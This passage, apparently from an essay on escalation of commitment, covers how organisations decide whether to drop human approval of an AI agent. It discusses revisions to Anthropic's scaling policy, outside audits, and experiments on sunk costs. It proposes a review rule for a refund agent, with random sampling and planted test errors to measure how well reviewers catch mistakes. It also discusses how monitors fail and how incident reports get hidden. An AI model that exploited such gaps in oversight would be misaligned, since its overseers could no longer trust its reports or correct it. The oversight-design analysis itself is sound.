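Loosening a threshold after a system fails to meet it can be a sign of escalation. Anthropic says it restructured its Responsible Scaling Policy before reaching the higher levels, though it admits that some models had "clearly approached" thresholds. The reasons it gave mostly concerned rivals and measurement, so past commitments are not the best explanation. Anthropic has kept revising the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Both have the same division into recommendations for the industry, a roadmap and risk reports.

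Anthropic held back later in the year even without the pledge. It paused some training in the summer, and on 30 November it announced a six-week delay to the release of its latest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That statement gives a date but no measurable standard, and leaves Anthropic to judge its own progress. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release, which need not limit how the company uses a model internally.

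*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One rise is weak evidence about how investors see caution in general, but it shows that a company can announce a delay without its share price falling. Executives who fear the market's reaction might want to know that.

Non-binding goals can also get results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February, of finding ways round the company's chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic reports finishing on 6 October 2026. It made the comparison itself, so outsiders have to trust its account.

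### Clear standards and accountability

Ambiguous results like those from Anthropic's biological tests seem to encourage escalation. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) gave people repeated chances to spend money on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback and others received feedback that was hard to interpret. Then everyone received bad news. Only those who had received unclear feedback increased their spending. This fits Bowen's argument that people need a credible standard before they can recognise failure.

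A minimum target set in advance provides such a standard. Supporters of these targets cite a 1992 comparison of remedies by Simonson and Staw, which is better known for its finding about accountability. People who expected to justify how they had made a decision put less into a failing course of action, while those who expected to justify the result tended to put in more. A manager who will be judged on results has reason to try to rescue the project, but one who has to defend their reasoning may look at the evidence more carefully.

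The accountability finding has not held up. In the 2021 replication that FORRT lists, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues kept as close as possible to the original materials and procedure and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found none in a second experiment with more participants and stronger accountability. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) ran two experiments and found no effect of accountability on people's tendency to avoid losses. These results don't count against minimum targets, which are a separate remedy.

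Boards may still have good reason to judge managers by their reasoning rather than their results. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) dispute that this is always better, but they found that it improved some kinds of judgement. It also suits decisions about rare disasters. A board can read the test reports straight away, but if it waits for results, it will probably never find out whether the manager who dropped the approval step was careful or lucky.

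### Handing the decision to someone else

Staw and Ross recommended in 1987 that organisations change managers partway through a project, or have different people make the first decision and later ones. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm.

The managers read about a $1 million sale that their company had set aside $100,000 to win. It had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or risk the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing would cost another $20,000 on average. Half read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Barton and colleagues also varied whether the managers read that the first decision had shown good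 or poor judgement. The numbers who chose to continue were:

| Verdict on the first decision | Manager had made it | Predecessor had made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the original managers continued, compared with 45% of the replacements. Changing the decision maker seemed to help only when the original managers had been told their judgement was good. After harsh feedback, the original managers were slightly more willing to stop than the replacements, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

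Staw and Ross had also suggested reassuring managers that a failed decision had been reasonable, so they would feel free to stop. But in this experiment, reassurance made the original managers more willing to continue. Barton and colleagues concluded that companies should keep the same managers and present disappointing results to them in negative terms.

The experiment doesn't fully support that advice. The managers who read praise also saw their options described as possible gains, while the others saw them described as losses, so the wording may have mattered more than the praise. The managers also received accurate facts they could not hide, but in a real company, managers who expect harsh feedback may stop reporting bad results.

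The prospect of being replaced can also lead people to hide problems. In a 2002 study of banks, McNamara and colleagues found that lenders avoided downgrading loans because a downgrade would bring intervention. A team that runs an AI agent could similarly record a harmful error as harmless if the true label would mean giving up control of the agent.

*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) retested the idea of a new decision maker, with mixed results. According to FORRT, the first of its two experiments found no evidence that the pattern was stable over time. Other experiments suggest that people with no responsibility for a project, such as newcomers, are more likely to abandon it too early. That mistake does little damage when the decision is whether to restore human approval. If the refund agent's error rate is really 0.03%, an overcautious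 newcomer wastes $8,000 a month.

### Letting outsiders see the bad news

All these remedies fail if nobody records the bad result or if whoever records it tells no one. Staw and Ross therefore wanted organisations to reward honest reports as much as successful projects. Berg and colleagues' experiments on hidden information also suggest that openness would help.

Outside auditors are most useful if they choose what to examine. Suppose a developer has run 1,000 long internal tests of a model and failed to report a serious incident in 5% of them. An auditor who reads the logs of 30 randomly chosen runs has a

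1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%,

chance of finding at least one. If the developer chooses the 30 runs, the auditor may find none. If the incidents affect only 1% of runs, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including one, and the auditor would need about 300 to be 95% sure.

Companies can also report incidents to a regulator or to one another, but the recipients then depend on the company's own account. Cruise's first written reports to the US road safety regulator did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An auditor who could read the car's logs would not have needed to rely on those reports.

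AI developers have promised more outside checking than they have accepted. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But the policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts from the published version. In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials. Williams and Freund say the company is judging its own work.

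Governments have begun to ask for more. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The dates put into practice a voluntary accord that they had signed in September. Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports. In early December 2026, these measures stood as follows:

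| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk reports | In use since February 2026 |
| Anthropic's method for testing its own safeguards | Finished in October, by its own account |
| Outside auditors at six companies | Promised by 31 December 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework on the pace of development | Promised by 15 January 2027 |
| Minimum standards for companies' internal controls, under the accord | Due by 31 January 2027 |
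| Evaluators who work inside AI companies with employees' access | Proposed for legislation |

The auditors are due to arrive a month before the standards. Until the standards exist, the auditors can describe what a company does but will struggle to say that it has failed.

The last measure in the table comes from Amodei (2026), who argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation also include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing. Evaluators with the same access as employees could choose which logs to read, so a company would find it much harder to show them only its good results. The evaluators would also need the right to publish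 what they found.

### A rule for the refund agent

The company with the refund agent could combine several of these remedies in a short rule and give it to staff and customers before the trial begins:

1. For three months, a person approves every action. Approval may end only if reviewers catch no more than 12 harmful errors in that time.
2. After that, a person still approves every irreversible action and a random fifth of the rest.
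3. The head of internal audit, who did not choose the agent and earns nothing from its savings, classifies the errors and decides whether the agent has met the standard.
4. The head of internal audit does this on the first working day of each quarter. Nobody may move the date for a launch or a demonstration.
5. If reviewers have caught four or more harmful errors in the random fifth during the quarter, full approval returns that day for at least three months.
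6. The company keeps enough trained reviewers for this and practises the return twice a year.

The number 12 comes from the break-even error rate of 0.05%. At that rate, the agent would make 15 harmful errors in 30,000 actions, and reviewers who catch 80% of them would find 12. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would pass this test only about 0.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.03% would fail it about 3% of the time. In a one-month trial with a limit of four errors, each of these wrong results would occur about 10% of the time. If the agent's error rate is 0.03%, the two extra months of full review cost the company $16,000 more than they save. If the agent made no harmful errors, they would cost $40,000.

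Approving a random fifth of the actions costs $4,000 a month but, at an error rate of 0.03%, prevents about $2,400 of harm a month, so the information costs the company about $1,600 a month. If the agent got worse and its error rate rose to 0.1%, reviewers would catch four or more errors in the first quarter about 71% of the time, and in at least one of the first two quarters about 91% of the time. If the error rate stayed at 0.03%, they would still catch that many in about 6% of quarters, which is a false alarm roughly once every four years.

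These figures depend heavily on the reviewers' attention. Paid testers of Anthropic's coding agent caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the reviewers caught the same share of harmful errors, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would trigger the return of full approval in only about 1% of quarters. The head of internal audit could measure the share they catch by secretly planting 50 fake errors a quarter and blocking any that reviewers missed. If they missed many of them, a low error count would be weak evidence that the agent makes few errors.

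To be able to step back, an organisation also needs to keep enough reviewers. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and each check costs $2, a check takes four minutes. Checking 10,000 actions a month then takes about 670 hours, or four full-time jobs, while checking a fifth of them takes less than one full-time job. The company would have to give the other three or so reviewers different work and keep them in practice.

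Experiments support some parts of the rule better than others. Kristal and Dorison's results support announcing the rule early and stating a concrete condition, though their experiments did not involve AI projects. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger's results support using clear numbers. The evidence for bringing in a new decision maker is mixed. The better reason to involve the head of internal audit is that this person gains nothing by misclassifying an error.

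None of these experiments tested random sampling, a fixed review date or a rehearsed return to human approval. The case for random sampling rests on arithmetic, and for the other two on projects that went wrong. Denver's new airport, for example, stayed closed for months after its automated baggage system failed, because the city had no conventional system ready and had to build one.
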